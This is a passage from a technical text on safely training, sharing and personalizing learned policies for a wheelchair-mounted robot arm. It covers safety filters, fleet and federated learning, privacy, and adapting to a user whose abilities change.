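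RECAP more than doubled hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One trained policy made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Both policies had already practiced, so these runs don't show that a robot can practice unattended for that long.

People supervised the learning at every stage by demonstrating the task, judging each attempt and correcting mistakes. Remote help can continue in commercial use. A Physical Intelligence page describes a partner that folds laundry for homes and laundromats and counts interventions by its remote specialists as one measure of how well the robots work. In Dana's home, a remote operator could watch practice sessions and take over the arm, but couldn't pick up a tumbler that had rolled under the table.

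One of the paper's examples shows why somebody has to be there. A robot trying to take a water filter out of a refrigerator tipped the filter over. The value function correctly identified the mistake, but only from a recording of water filters already falling, so it helps only the next policy avoid the accident.

Another drawback of measuring progress by time is that it can favor fast movement near a person. An arm that approaches Dana's face twice as fast needs half as many steps. If some attempts happened to be faster, RECAP's calculation would tend to mark those as positive and the careful ones as negative. The engineer would have to exclude the approach to Dana's face from practice or stop counting time there.

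RECAP's cycle does suit the testing described earlier. *Physical AI* points out that the policy changes only between rounds of data collection, so engineers can validate each new version independently. A method that adjusts the weights after every movement would leave engineers no fixed version to test.

### Why a limit on average failures isn't enough

Researchers often add safety to reinforcement learning as a constraint:

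maximize J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected cost of unsafe events, and d is the highest cost the engineer will accept. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) use a cost of 1 for any failure that needs a person to put it right, such as a spill or a broken glass, and 0 otherwise. Their limit applies to the near future, the next H steps:

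C_H = Σ γⁱ · P(failure at step t + i), for i from 0 to H

where γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

An arm can meet such a limit and still have accidents. If it makes 20 practice attempts a day and 1% of them end in a failure that needs human help, it has an 18% chance of at least one such failure on any given day and will average about six a month.

The average also doesn't show how bad each failure is. If the penalty is 1 for a spill and 100 for a burn, a policy that spills in 10% of attempts has an expected penalty of 0.1, the same as a policy that never spills but burns Dana once in a thousand attempts. If the penalty can only be 0 or 1, a spill and a burn count the same.

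Limiting the average cost to exactly zero leaves no chance of an unsafe event, because costs are never negative. *SafeMimic* (2025), a method for learning household tasks from a video, sets its limit to zero. However, a real robot has to estimate which movements are unsafe, and some of its estimates will be wrong.

### Predicting a failure and backing out

Li and colleagues' method trains three programs before practice begins: a policy for the task, a world model that predicts failures over the next few movements, and a recovery policy that learns from demonstrations how to get away from situations that are about to go wrong. At each step, the world model estimates C_H for the movement the task policy has chosen. If the estimate is above the limit, the recovery policy moves the arm instead. Only the task policy learns during practice, so the protection stays the same.

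The researchers tested this protection on a real arm that pushed objects and kicked a ball. For each task, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes steering the arm by remote control to demonstrate the task, recoveries and failures. The arm then practiced for 50 attempts. It had 73.1% fewer failures with the protection than with the same learning method alone. That figure counts each moment spent in failure, so one long failure can count for more than several short ones.

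Task scores also rose by 11.3% on average, which matches the change from before practice to after it. Calculated the same way, the unprotected arm improved by 15%, although it started with lower scores and finished behind on two of the three tasks. Scores also varied widely between runs. The results therefore support the claim of fewer failures better than the claim of faster learning.

If the reduction carried over to Dana's kitchen, one failure every five days would become one about every 19 days. Someone would also have to demonstrate failures, which is easy when the failure is steering a tumbler off the edge of a tray, but nobody can record a straw hitting Dana's eye. The system checks the scene about five times a second, so an arm moving at 10 centimeters a second travels 2 centimeters between checks. In one test a person moved the obstacle, a decorative flower, but the robot did not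 have to avoid the person.

SafeMimic (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) checks every movement before the robot tries it. The robot starts from a video of a person doing the task and generates variations on the person's movements. Programs trained in simulation then estimate the risk of each variation, with one program for each type of failure, such as a collision, too much force or a dropped object. The highest estimate is used as the variation's risk, and the robot carries out the variation with the lowest risk. If every option looks unsafe, it reverses its last movement and tries something else. After 50 movements without success, it goes back and changes its grip.

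When a wheeled robot practiced seven household tasks with the safety checks, 0.6% of its movements were unsafe, compared with 14.2% without them. Final success rates ranged from 40% to 100% across the tasks. The robot took about 15 minutes to learn each stretch of handling an object.

The 0.6% is a rate per movement, and an attempt contains many of them. With 50 independent movements, the chance that at least one is unsafe is

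1 − 0.994⁵⁰ = 26%

A person watched every run and flagged the unsafe movements. None of the listed failures is specifically about hurting someone. The robot can close a drawer again by reversing its movement, but as Bahety and colleagues acknowledge, it can't pick up a dropped object that way. It also needs to have encountered similar situations in simulation, and the simulated kitchens didn't include a person who coughs.

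### Filters that can be adjusted or that shorten a movement

What counts as a failure can depend on the day. *AnySafe*, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), lets a user show the robot a picture of the outcome to avoid. A world model turns camera images into short numerical summaries, and a second network learns to measure how similar two summaries are in ways that matter for safety. The filter then applies the rule

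use the planned movement if V(z′; z_c) > δ, otherwise use the safe one

where z′ is the predicted next situation, z_c is the summary of the forbidden picture, and V estimates how far the robot can still keep from that outcome. The threshold δ sets the margin. The researchers choose it using pairs of labeled images, so that the filter recognizes at least, say, 90% of situations that a person would call similar to the picture. This guarantee covers the similarity measure but not V, which can have errors of its own.

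In the real-world test, a person steered an arm that swept small objects across a table with a brush, and the filter kept the objects out of the region shown in the picture. Fewer than 2% of the recorded states came closer than the threshold allowed. The arm wasn't learning at the time, so the test doesn't show how well the filter works during trial-and-error practice. The world model needed 1,300 recordings of that table, and the picture of the forbidden region had to resemble something in them.

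Dana's aide could use such a filter to mark the edge of the counter as off limits for the tumbler. But because a user can adjust the filter with a picture, a wrong picture can loosen it. It should therefore only add to the restrictions in the arm's fixed safety filter, not replace them.

*X-Safe* uses a method called action masking, which limits the policy to movements from a safe region. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) find the region by generating 1,024 random joint positions close to the arm's current one and checking each for collisions in a simulator. Software cuts away the parts with collisions and repeats the process until a statistical test passes. It then shortens the planned movement in proportion to the free space:

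a_safe = a · (distance to the edge of the safe region / longest possible movement)

Suppose a joint can turn by up to 1.5 degrees per step, and the safe region ends after 0.5 degrees. A planned turn of 0.9 degrees is scaled down to 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.3 degrees. Stopping the turn at 0.5 degrees instead would leave the arm right next to the obstacle, where it would need more corrections.

The researchers put an obstacle in the path of a real arm that had learned to place objects in a bin. Without masking, the arm hit something in all 25 runs. With masking, it hit nothing in 25 runs, though that is too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to 11%. Its success rate fell from 52% to 44%, and successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54. In simulation, masking cut collisions from 31.3% of time steps to at most 0.04%, while success fell from 73.3% to 66.4%.

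X-Safe's mathematical guarantee does not rule out collisions. For each movement, it gives 99.5% confidence that at most 2% of the region labeled safe is unsafe. For a chunk of 25 movements, the chance that at least one region exceeds that 2% limit could be as high as 25 × 0.5% = 12.5%. The method also requires the positions of all objects and the assumption that they hardly move. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving people and spilled liquids to future work. A rule against all contact would also need an exception for a straw meant to reach someone's lips.

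None of these methods works well when every movement does some harm, such as when Dana coughs and her face comes forward onto the straw. *FAITH*, by Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), measures harm by its worst moment instead of its average. Its filter changes the robot's planned movement as little as possible to keep the predicted harm below zero, the threshold for unsafe. If no movement can do that, it chooses the one with the least predicted harm. In simulation, a walking humanoid robot stayed clear of a person with a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of its unfiltered reward. It also learned to fall away from the person when pushed hard. But boxes stood in for the person, and the researchers report no failure rates for the physical robot.

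In FAITH, the policy learns with the filter switched on, and its objective contains only the task reward. This avoids balancing safety against success in one formula. But the policy isn't rewarded for slowing down by itself, and the filter slows the robot anyway. Such practice could therefore cause safety drift that shows up only in the log of the policy's own commands.

In these studies, people steered robots, watched them and moved obstacles, but none of their physical tests measured whether a robot that was still learning could avoid hurting someone within its reach.

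### Where the cup can be practiced

The robot should practice less around people who have less protection from it. The following order is a judgment based on what could go wrong.

| How the arm practices | Who or what is at risk | Parts of the cup task it suits |
|---|---|---|
| in simulation | nobody | reaching past the kettle, first versions of a new grasp |
| on the real arm, with Dana in another room | the tumbler, the counter, anyone who walks in | lifting an empty tumbler and putting it back |
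| small variations on a tested movement, during real use | Dana's drink, and Dana if she is within reach | the height of the grip on a cold drink at the counter |
| free exploration | everything within reach | none, outside simulation |

Practice starts in simulation because failures there do no damage, and even the 50,000 or so attempts that Hu and colleagues' method needs are feasible. But the policy may learn to exploit mistakes in the simulator. *Physical AI* warns of this for learned world models, where a policy can get a higher score than it would in reality. If the simulated tumbler is less slippery than Dana's, the arm may settle on a light grip that drops the real one. A later test on the real arm would catch that, provided the tumbler is wet in some of the trials.

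Dana's robot arm is attached to her wheelchair, so it can practice without her only when she is in bed. Her brother could park the chair at the kitchen counter in the evening, set out the tray and an empty tumbler, and stay in the next room to put the tumbler back when it falls. At one attempt a minute, half an hour would give 30 attempts, so the 50 that Li and colleagues used would take two evenings. Overnight practice would allow more attempts, but a dropped tumbler would end it and probably wake Dana. The arm also needs a sensor that stops it if someone comes within reach, because her brother may forget that it is switched on.

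The next option is small variation during ordinary use. The engineer starts from a tested movement a₀ and lets the arm try

a = a₀ + u, with every part of u between −ρ and ρ

where ρ is the largest change allowed. If the tested grip is 6 centimeters above the counter and ρ is 1 centimeter, the arm tries heights from 5 to 7 centimeters. Because the range is small, the engineer can test its extremes beforehand. If height, angle and closing speed each vary, there are eight combinations of extremes. With eight drinks a day, 50 attempts would take just over six days. The aide should be there for them, because otherwise each failed grip could cost Dana a drink, and with only two or three drinks during her visits, they would take about three weeks.

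A robot that tries only small variations can't find a very different solution. In six of SafeMimic's seven tasks, the robot had to change its grasp before it succeeded. If Dana's tumbler needs a grip from the side and the arm has only learned to grip from above, moving its fingers by a centimeter won't help. The arm should learn a new grip like that from simulation or a demonstration, and can then refine it by trying small variations.

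Free exploration means the robot tries movements without a tested starting point. It can find solutions nobody thought of, but in a narrow kitchen the arm can also knock over a kettle. Free exploration belongs in simulation, or in a laboratory where nothing within the arm's reach can hurt anyone.

### Tasks that should never be practiced on a person

The arm should never learn by trial and error to bring a straw to Dana's mouth, wipe her face or pull a blanket off it. The same goes for handling anything hot or sharp near her, or carrying anything heavy above her body. Reinforcement learning compares good attempts with bad ones, so it needs some bad ones. A bad attempt with a tumbler on a tray only makes a noise, but one with a straw could injure her eye. And if a blanket is covering her mouth, she can't wait while the arm tries different ways of removing it.

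The arm can practice these movements on the mannequin's head from the earlier tests. That won't reveal what Dana finds comfortable, which is much of the purpose of personalization, but she can express a preference without the arm experimenting on her, by choosing between two stopping distances that have both passed their tests. She knows before each approach which distance the arm will use. This is slower than letting the arm search by trial and error, and it may miss an approach she would have liked better.

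Practice at the counter can still affect what happens at Dana's face. Suppose the arm learns that the tumbler slips less if it grips 3 centimeters lower. The tip of the straw is then 3 centimeters higher above the gripper, so if the arm brings its gripper to the usual place, the straw will point at her nose. A new grip therefore needs the full series of mannequin tests before Dana drinks from a tumbler held that way, even though the arm learned the grip without going near her.

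## Pooling experience from many homes into a shared policy

Dana asks for about eight drinks a day, so her robot arm gets few chances to learn. A hundred arms like hers would make about 800 attempts a day, and some of their users may already own the tumbler that her arm keeps dropping. Roboticists use the term "fleet" for a group of robots that share a policy or its training data.

Fleet learning works in a cycle:

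1. Each robot works with the current policy and records its attempts and any corrections.
2. The robots send this experience to a central computer.
3. The central computer trains one policy on the whole fleet's experience.
4. Every robot receives the new version, and the cycle starts again.

Wang, Li and colleagues (*Learning while Deploying*, 2026) ran this cycle with 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea. In four hours, the fleet collected about 60 hours of attempts and human takeovers. A single policy averaged 0.95 across all eight tasks. On the four longest tasks it scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. The abstract calls the 0.95 a success rate, but on the long tasks robots earn points for each step, with half a point for a step that needed a second try. A robot can therefore score 0.91 and still fail to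 finish more than 9% of its attempts.

The robots in that study received a new policy version every 50 training steps, which leaves no time for anyone to test it. Home robots need much less frequent updates, and each version must pass its tests and get Dana's approval before it is installed on her robot arm.

### Sharing recordings, weight updates or finished policies

| What each home sends | What the center does | Main drawback |
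|---|---|---|
| recordings | trains one policy on all of them | video of the home leaves the home |
| changes to the weights (federated learning) | averages them and sends out the result, over many rounds | each home needs a computer that can train the policy |
| a finished policy (policy merging) | combines the weights of separately trained policies | the policies may be too different to combine |

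Sharing recordings gives engineers the most to work with. They can watch a failed attempt, remove a bad recording and retrain.

In federated learning, the recordings stay in the home. The center sends out the weights, a computer in each home trains them briefly on local recordings, and the center averages the changes:

θ_new = θ_old + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here Δₖ is home k's change to the weights θ, nₖ is its number of training examples, and n is the total for all homes.

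In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared federated training with training on pooled recordings, using 40 simulated tasks divided among eight sites. π0.5 succeeded 97.5% of the time with federated training and 97.0% with pooled recordings. SmolVLA, a smaller policy with much less pretraining, succeeded 75.3% of the time with federated training and 90.0% with pooled recordings. The researchers' explanation for this gap is that each site had to change SmolVLA's weights a lot, so the sites' versions drifted apart and their average worked badly.

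On real arms, even π0.5 did worse with federated training than with training on pooled recordings. Federated training reached 55.0% with two sites, compared with 70.8% for pooled recordings, and 43.3% with three sites, compared with 67.8%. The federated policy usually reached the right cube but then failed to grip it firmly or stack it precisely. All the arms were the same model, yet the recorded positions of one wrist joint differed by about 102 degrees between two of the sites. The researchers think differences in calibration were the main cause, though the sites also had different operators, cameras and lighting. Wheelchair arms would probably differ at least as much, since each has its own mount and camera positions.

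Federated learning also requires sending a lot of data. Sending all of π0.5's weights takes 7.2 gigabytes per round. An adapter takes only 0.24 gigabytes per round and reached the same score in simulation, but it needed about 100 rounds.

*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) describes an older approach in which each robot trains its own policy and a central server merges the trained weights. The robots send megabytes a day instead of terabytes. Merging is difficult if the policies started from different weights, because the same weight can then serve a different function in each policy.

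### Collective Experience Learning

Earlier fleet systems such as Fleet-DAgger and Sirius-Fleet focused on sharing a few human supervisors among many robots. Collective Experience Learning, published in October 2026, is meant to work without expert corrections after the first stage of training. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) tested it on up to 96 two-armed robots made by AgiBot, which also took part in the study.

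The robots learn by copying the fleet's successful attempts, and the failures determine which parts of those attempts they practice most:

1. The robots attempt the task by themselves, and an operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. Software stores the successful attempts. From each failed attempt, it takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions, ending a third of a second before the recording stops.
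3. It searches every stored success for the stretch that looks most like those three seconds. The successful robot may have moved up to twice as slowly.
4. It keeps the ten closest matches and adds a second before and after each one.
5. Training then uses the movements in these stretches more often. It never copies the movements that failed.

For example, if a robot drops a charger while passing it from one gripper to the other, the software finds moments when other robots were about to make the same transfer and succeeded. Each chunk of movements has a priority w, which sets how often training uses it. After each search, the software updates the priority:

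w_new = 0.88 · w_old + (share of the chunk inside a retrieved stretch)

A new chunk starts with a priority of 0.5. Each update multiplies that priority by 0.88, so old failures count less over time, and adds 1 if a retrieved stretch covers the whole chunk. After one update, a fully covered chunk has a priority of 1.44 and an uncovered chunk has a priority of 0.44, so training uses the covered chunk about three times as often.

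Before this stage, the policies had learned from demonstrations and then, through HG-DAgger, from expert takeovers on several robots. The table compares success rates before and after learning from the fleet's own attempts. Each figure comes from 120 trials, and the policies ran on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Before | After | People steering the robot |
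|---|---|---|---|---|
| arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| packing a phone into its box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

The gain on the flower task is a single trial, but the gains on the other four tasks are large. The final success rate for packing a phone, 118 of 120 trials, is compatible with a true rate of about 94% to 99.5%.

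Yu and colleagues also report that their method beat RECAP by 11.5 percentage points on average. That comparison is less convincing because RECAP went through only one round of improvement instead of the usual several. For packing phones, RECAP learned from 458 new recordings, whereas the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts.

### Small fleets can make the policy worse

On the phone-packing task, the policy's initial success rate was 79.2%. The rate was lower after the policy learned from 4 robots (50.8%) or 8 (70.8%), and higher after it learned from 16 (86.7%), 32 (92.5%) or 64 (95.0%). On the phone-charging task, learning from 2 robots lowered the success rate from 60.0% to 40.0%, but learning from 4 raised it to 90.0%. The researchers suggest that small fleets don't collect enough kinds of success to match their failures.

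Every robot practiced for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The results don't show whether a small fleet could match a larger one by practicing longer, or whether the policy needs experience from many different robots.

Collecting successes isn't enough, either. With 16 robots, a version that sampled all successful attempts equally, without using the failures to choose among them, scored 64.2% on phone packing, 15 points lower than before training.

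A supplier with a dozen customers should be cautious about fleet learning, because a policy trained on data from so few homes may be worse than the original.

### What the 96 robots had that homes lack

The 96 robots all did the same task at the same site, and each task had its own policy. In Dana's home, however, one policy has to handle the cup, the refrigerator and the blanket, and her cup and counter differ from everyone else's.

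Operators judged all 9,834 attempts and reset the scene after each one, in about seven hours of operation. At eight drinks a day, 96 homes would make as many attempts in 13 days, but nobody would be there to judge most of them. A scale in the gripper could weigh the cup before and after each drink. If the cup is lighter, Dana has probably drunk from it, unless it spilled. *ForgeVLA* (2026) addresses missing instructions, another gap in home recordings, by having software choose the most likely instruction from a fixed list. A rare request such as "pull the blanket down" might not be on that list, and the recording would then get the wrong label.

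Expert corrections also accounted for almost three quarters of the improvement. Average success over the five tasks was 36.3% after training on demonstrations, 81.0% after expert corrections, and 97.3% after the robots learned from the fleet's own attempts. For an arm that brings drinks, the supplier would have to provide these corrections, collected from several arms in different kitchens. When the researchers used corrections from only one robot, success on the test robots fell from 15.8% to 0.8% on the phone-charging task and from 63.3% to 1.7% on the stool task. They suspect that the policy had overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

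Finally, no robot in the study worked within reach of a user's face.

### How an average can hide harm

Suppose a supplier updates the shared policy in 100 homes. In 95 of them, the success rate rises by 4 percentage points, and in the other 5 it falls by 30. The average change is

(95 × 4 − 5 × 30) / 100 = +2.3 points

so the update looks like an improvement. If Dana is one of the five and her arm used to succeed 90% of the time, it now succeeds 60% of the time. At eight drinks a day, she goes from about one failure a day to three.

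Trying the update in a few homes first might not reveal this. If the supplier picks ten of the 100 homes at random, there is a 58% chance that it picks none of the five.

Duan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulation. Average success over 40 tasks was 4.75 points lower when each site did not share part of the GR00T policy than when the sites shared all of it. Most of that difference came from two tasks at one of the eight sites.

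Nobody has measured how a shared policy affects users with unusual bodies or input devices, but there are several reasons to expect them among the five:

- They supply fewer examples. If 99 homes contribute 500 examples each and Dana's contributes 50, the federated average gives her home's changes a weight of 0.1%.
- Their arms fail more often. In Collective Experience Learning, only successful attempts supply movements to copy, so a home where the arm often fails has less influence on the policy. In the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts, while two others failed in most of theirs.
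- Their failures may retrieve the wrong examples. The software keeps the ten closest matches even if none of them is close, and gives a poor match as much extra priority as a good one. If Dana has slid to the right in her chair and the straw misses her mouth, the closest successes may all show people sitting upright. The training would then reinforce the movement that missed.
- Their corrections are harder to give. A user with a joystick can report a dozen small faults while Dana is reporting one, so the center hears more about the joystick user's problems.

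### Protecting the users who lose out

The supplier should report the average result, but also results for each home and for groups of similar users, such as people who share an input device, a range of head movement or the side on which the arm is mounted. A 30-point drop is easy to see even in one home. In 25 drinks, Dana would normally have two or three failures, but after the update she would have about ten. The first homes to receive a release should include unusual users who have agreed to take part, with an aide present. Very small groups raise a privacy problem, however, because a published result for "C4 injury, three-pad head array, arm on the right" might describe only Dana.

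Another remedy is to give everyone the same base policy and keep each user's changes in a private adapter. Dana's arm can then use better grasps learned across the fleet while the adapter keeps her own approach angle. Duan and colleagues split the policy itself. Sites shared either the part that processes images and language or the part that produces movements, and kept the rest private. This raised SmolVLA's score from 75.3% to as much as 85.8%, but did not improve π0.5's score. The shared part alone scored 0%, so a new customer with no private part yet would have received an arm that couldn't complete any tasks. A complete shared base avoids this problem because it works without the adapter.

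However, Dana's adapter was trained to correct one base. If the next base already approaches from lower down, her adapter may push the cup lower still. Every new base therefore needs testing with each user's adapter, and some adapters will need retraining.

Dana should also be able to stay on an old version that works for her. The supplier can keep security fixes separate from policy updates, so that refusing a new grasp doesn't leave her arm open to attack. In a federated system, staying on an old version also has a downside for other users, because the changes her home calculates apply to the old weights and the center can't simply add them to the new ones. Any recordings she chooses to share would still be usable.

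### Cameras in the bedroom and bathroom

The arm's cameras go wherever Dana's wheelchair does, so they are present when the aide washes and dresses her and when visitors come. *FedVLA* (2025) notes that training samples from people's homes often expose private information. Even a log without video would show when Dana eats and sleeps, and that she is alone in the house between 9:30 and 12:30.

Federated learning keeps the video at home, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. *RoboFL* (2026), which describes a federated method for robot arms, warns that an attacker may still be able to extract information from the weight updates. It names two stronger protections, neither of which its own method includes:

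- With secure aggregation, the center can read only the sum of many homes' updates, never a single one.
- With differential privacy, software limits how much any one home can change the result and adds random noise, so that nobody can tell from the policy whether a particular home took part.

Differential privacy could make the shared policy worse for Dana because it hides what is unique to one home, which may include the way she needs her cup brought.

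Some protections are physical or procedural rather than mathematical. The arm could record only while it is carrying out a request, and never in the bathroom. A cover over the lens would let Dana and her aide see that the camera is off. Recordings could stay on the arm for a week so her brother can review them with her and delete any she doesn't want to share. The aide and the brother appear in the videos too, so they should also have to agree before any recordings leave the house.

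The bedroom is a harder case. If the arm never records there, the supplier will get no examples of pulling a blanket off somebody's mouth, and no single home can supply enough examples of that skill. The supplier could film volunteers or use a mannequin in a bed instead. Dana could also choose to share a single recording after watching it.

Before she joins, the supplier should tell her in writing what the arm records, what it sends, who can watch the recordings, how long the supplier keeps them and how she can leave. It should also tell her whether a remote operator can see through the cameras live, because that gives a stranger a view of her home even if the arm stores nothing. Deleting her recordings keeps them out of future training, but it doesn't remove their effect on policies already trained on them. The arm should work equally well for someone who refuses to share, apart from improvements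 that depend on their own data. Otherwise, a person who needs the arm to drink without help has no real choice about sharing.

### Faulty and malicious contributions

A knocked camera, a reversed "left" and "right", or a spill counted as a success would normally spoil only one arm's training, but the mistake can spread to other homes if a shared policy is trained on those recordings. Someone could also send false data on purpose, for example to make the arms misbehave when they see a certain object.

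A simple defense against faulty updates is to limit how much each home can contribute. Suppose 99 homes each send a change of 1 to a weight, and a faulty home sends a change of 1,000. The average change is about 11. If the center caps every contribution at 2, the average is 1.01, close to what the other homes sent. A cap doesn't stop errors shared by many homes, such as those from a batch of arms with the same calibration fault.

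The center can also reject contributions that look very different from the rest. But Dana's may look different because of her body, and filtering them out would make the shared policy even less suited to her. A person should review unusual contributions before the center discards them, first checking whether the camera has moved and whether the user confirmed the corrections. Secure aggregation makes this review impossible because it hides individual updates from the center. The supplier has to decide whether secure aggregation or human review matters more, or have each arm check its own recordings before it sends anything.

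None of these checks will catch everything, so the center should treat every new shared policy as a candidate, however many homes it learned from. The release record should list which homes contributed. If engineers later trace a fault to one home's data, they can remove that data and retrain, while the other arms go back to the last version that didn't use it.

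## Keeping the robot fitted to a user whose abilities change

Dana's robot arm can stop fitting her even if nobody updates its policy. Her injury stays at C4, but her neck tires by the afternoon, and years of pressing pads may leave her with neck pain. A user with a progressive disease can lose, one by one, the abilities needed to ask for something, correct the arm or refuse.

### From one afternoon to several years

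Fatigue changes a user's control of the robot within hours. In the home study by Yang and colleagues, the user seemed to miss several cues after a sleepless night. Infections and new drugs can affect control for days or weeks. For example, a bladder infection often worsens spasms in people with spinal cord injuries, and some drugs for spasms cause weakness.

Multiple sclerosis often comes in relapses that partly clear up, so the arm should save the settings from before a relapse. Muscular dystrophies usually progress over years. After a stroke or a recent injury, the user's control may improve, and the arm may then give more help than the user needs.

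Doctors track ALS with the ALSFRS-R, a questionnaire scored out of 48 that covers 12 functions, such as speech, swallowing, walking and breathing. Vasta, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-diagnostic ALSFRS-R slope provides limited incremental information*, studied 2,222 patients in an Italian registry. Among the 957 with a score about six months after diagnosis, the median loss was 0.96 points a month, and the middle half lost between 0.43 and 1.93. A 3-point loss therefore takes about three months at the median, seven weeks at the fast end of that range and seven months at the slow end.

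The true rates are probably higher, because people who decline quickly are less likely to reach the next assessment. Patients with a six-month score lived a median of 22.4 months after diagnosis, compared with 15.8 months for those without one.

A patient's earlier rate of decline also poorly predicts their later rate. The rate before diagnosis explained only 6.1% of the variation in the rate over the following six months, and even less after that. A therapist can't use a patient's history to set a reliable schedule for changing the robot, so somebody has to keep measuring the patient's abilities.

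The total score isn't enough to keep the robot fitted to the user, because a user can lose several points by becoming unable to walk while still working a head array as well as before. In *Accelerometry for remote monitoring of physical activity in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, participants lost an average of 0.44 points a month for movement, but only 0.13 for speech and swallowing.

### What changes for the arm

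| What changes | How the arm can fail | What may need adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy with the pads | it treats slips as corrections | the number of commands, or the input device |
| posture | the straw stops where her mouth used to be | the stopping point and the cameras |
| neck movement | she can't turn far enough to stop it | the angle that triggers a stop |
| swallowing | it delivers the drink and she chokes | the drink, the size of a sip, or whether it gives drinks at all |
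| speech | it misses "stop" or "lower" | the speech software, or a switch instead |
| the wish to do things herself | it gives too much help, or too little | how much of each movement she controls |

A loss of neck movement is easy to overlook. Suppose a safety rule stops the cup when Dana turns her head by more than 20 degrees. If stiffness limits her to 15 degrees, she can no longer trigger the stop, but the arm will still pass every test on a mannequin with a motorized neck.

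The robot's records can't show whether the user is swallowing safely. A person with ALS may start to inhale small amounts of drink, sometimes without coughing, while the robot still logs each delivery as successful. A speech-language therapist has to assess the person's swallowing, and after a choking episode the arm shouldn't give drinks until the therapist has decided what is safe.

### What it means when corrections stop

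The number of corrections in a week is

corrections = drinks × share that go wrong × share of those she corrects

A drop in corrections can mean that the arm has improved or that the user has become less able to correct it. Suppose Dana has 50 drinks a week. In spring, the straw stops in the wrong place for 20% of them and she corrects 80% of those mistakes, so the week's log contains 8 corrections. By autumn it contains 2. The arm may now go wrong only 5% of the time while she still corrects 80% of its mistakes, or it may be as bad as before while she manages to correct only 20% of them. She may also have come to like a position she used to correct, or have given up on correcting the arm.

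Users of an earlier version of Harvard's wearable arm support, which lifts a weak arm with an air-filled cushion, had trouble pushing their arms back down. According to *A Wearable Robot That Learns*, a news article from Harvard's engineering school, some weren't strong enough to overcome the robot's mistakes. Software that treated a lack of resistance as agreement would have wrongly recorded that these users accepted those mistakes. The article also quotes a participant with ALS who used to be right-handed and is now mostly left-handed. If she asked a robot to bring her cup from the other side, weakness could be a likelier reason than preference.

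To find out why the corrections stopped, someone has to measure Dana's abilities separately from the arm's performance. With the arm parked, software can prompt her to press the left pad, then the right. The correct press is known each time, so the robot's mistakes don't affect her score. A camera can separately measure how far the straw stops from her mouth.

Neither measurement shows whether she would object to a mistake. With her consent and an aide present, the arm could occasionally stop a few centimeters short of the usual place on purpose. If she used to correct that error but no longer does, her silence after other drinks is weak evidence that they went well.

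| Likely reason for fewer corrections | Presses on request | Where the straw stops | Response to a planned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| the arm has improved | as accurate as before | closer to the place she prefers | she corrects it |
| her preference has changed | as accurate as before | the same place, which she now chooses when asked | she corrects it if she dislikes it |
| she can no longer object | less accurate or slower | the same place, or a worse one | she tries to correct it, or can't |
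| she has given up | as accurate as before | the same place, or a worse one | she lets it pass, and says why when asked |

Short checks miss some changes. Suppose the system raises an alarm at four or more errors in 20 presses. If Dana's error rate rises from 5% to 20%, one check has a 59% chance of catching the change. Three weekly checks raise that to 93%, with about a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Her driving could provide more data without extra effort because it uses the same pads. Nejati Javaremi and Argall found that less smooth input was associated with greater difficulty, but heart rate variability was not.

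### How quickly the arm should adapt

Software can follow gradual changes by giving recent sessions more weight. With a factor of 0.95 per session, the update is

new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × latest measurement

A measurement from k sessions ago has 0.95ᵏ times the weight of the latest one. The weights sum to 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, so the estimate has an effective memory of 20 sessions. The latest 20 sessions carry about 64% of the weight, and older sessions carry the rest.

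In daily measurements of the position of Dana's mouth, a 4-centimeter shift to the right could be temporary, because she is having a bad day, or permanent, because she has a new cushion.

| Factor | Effective memory | How far one bad day moves the estimate | Sessions to cover 90% of a lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 sessions | 0.2 cm | 45 |
| 0.8 | 5 sessions | 0.8 cm | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2 sessions | 2 cm | 4 |

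A factor of 0.95 suits saved defaults, because one bad day hardly affects them. For the current drink, the arm should use the current position of Dana's mouth, as measured by the camera. The software could also keep both a fast and a slow estimate. If the two differ for several days, that is a reason to check Dana's posture and abilities before changing a saved setting.

A slow average can be dangerous when it measures an ability the user needs to stop the arm. If her neck loses 0.1 degrees of movement a day, a daily average that gives its previous value a weight of 0.95 will settle at 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 degrees above the true value. The arm should add restrictions immediately after one failed stop check and lift them only after several successful ones. This will sometimes cause a day of unnecessary supervision after a bad night, but that is better than leaving her with an arm she can't stop.

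The factor also has to be set for the right unit of time. If every drink counts as a session, 20 sessions last less than three days. If Dana spends three weeks in hospital, there are no sessions, so her old settings keep their full weight. Weighting by calendar days avoids this, but she would still need a new check when she comes home.

Giving recent recordings more weight works better for learning facts about Dana's body than for maintaining the arm's skills. With one session a day, a year-old recording of the arm pulling a blanket off her mouth would have less than a hundred-millionth of the weight of a new one, so it would have almost no effect on training.

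### Evidence from days to years

In *Personalized ML-based wearable robot control improves impaired arm function*, Arnold, Pathak and colleagues tested the later version of the Harvard support on five people after a stroke and four with ALS, for two or three days each. Sensors in a vest detected small movements, and a program trained on about 17 minutes of each person's data worked out whether that person wanted to raise, hold or lower the arm. It was right for 94.2% of movements on a later day without retraining, compared with 87.2% for a program trained on everybody's data.

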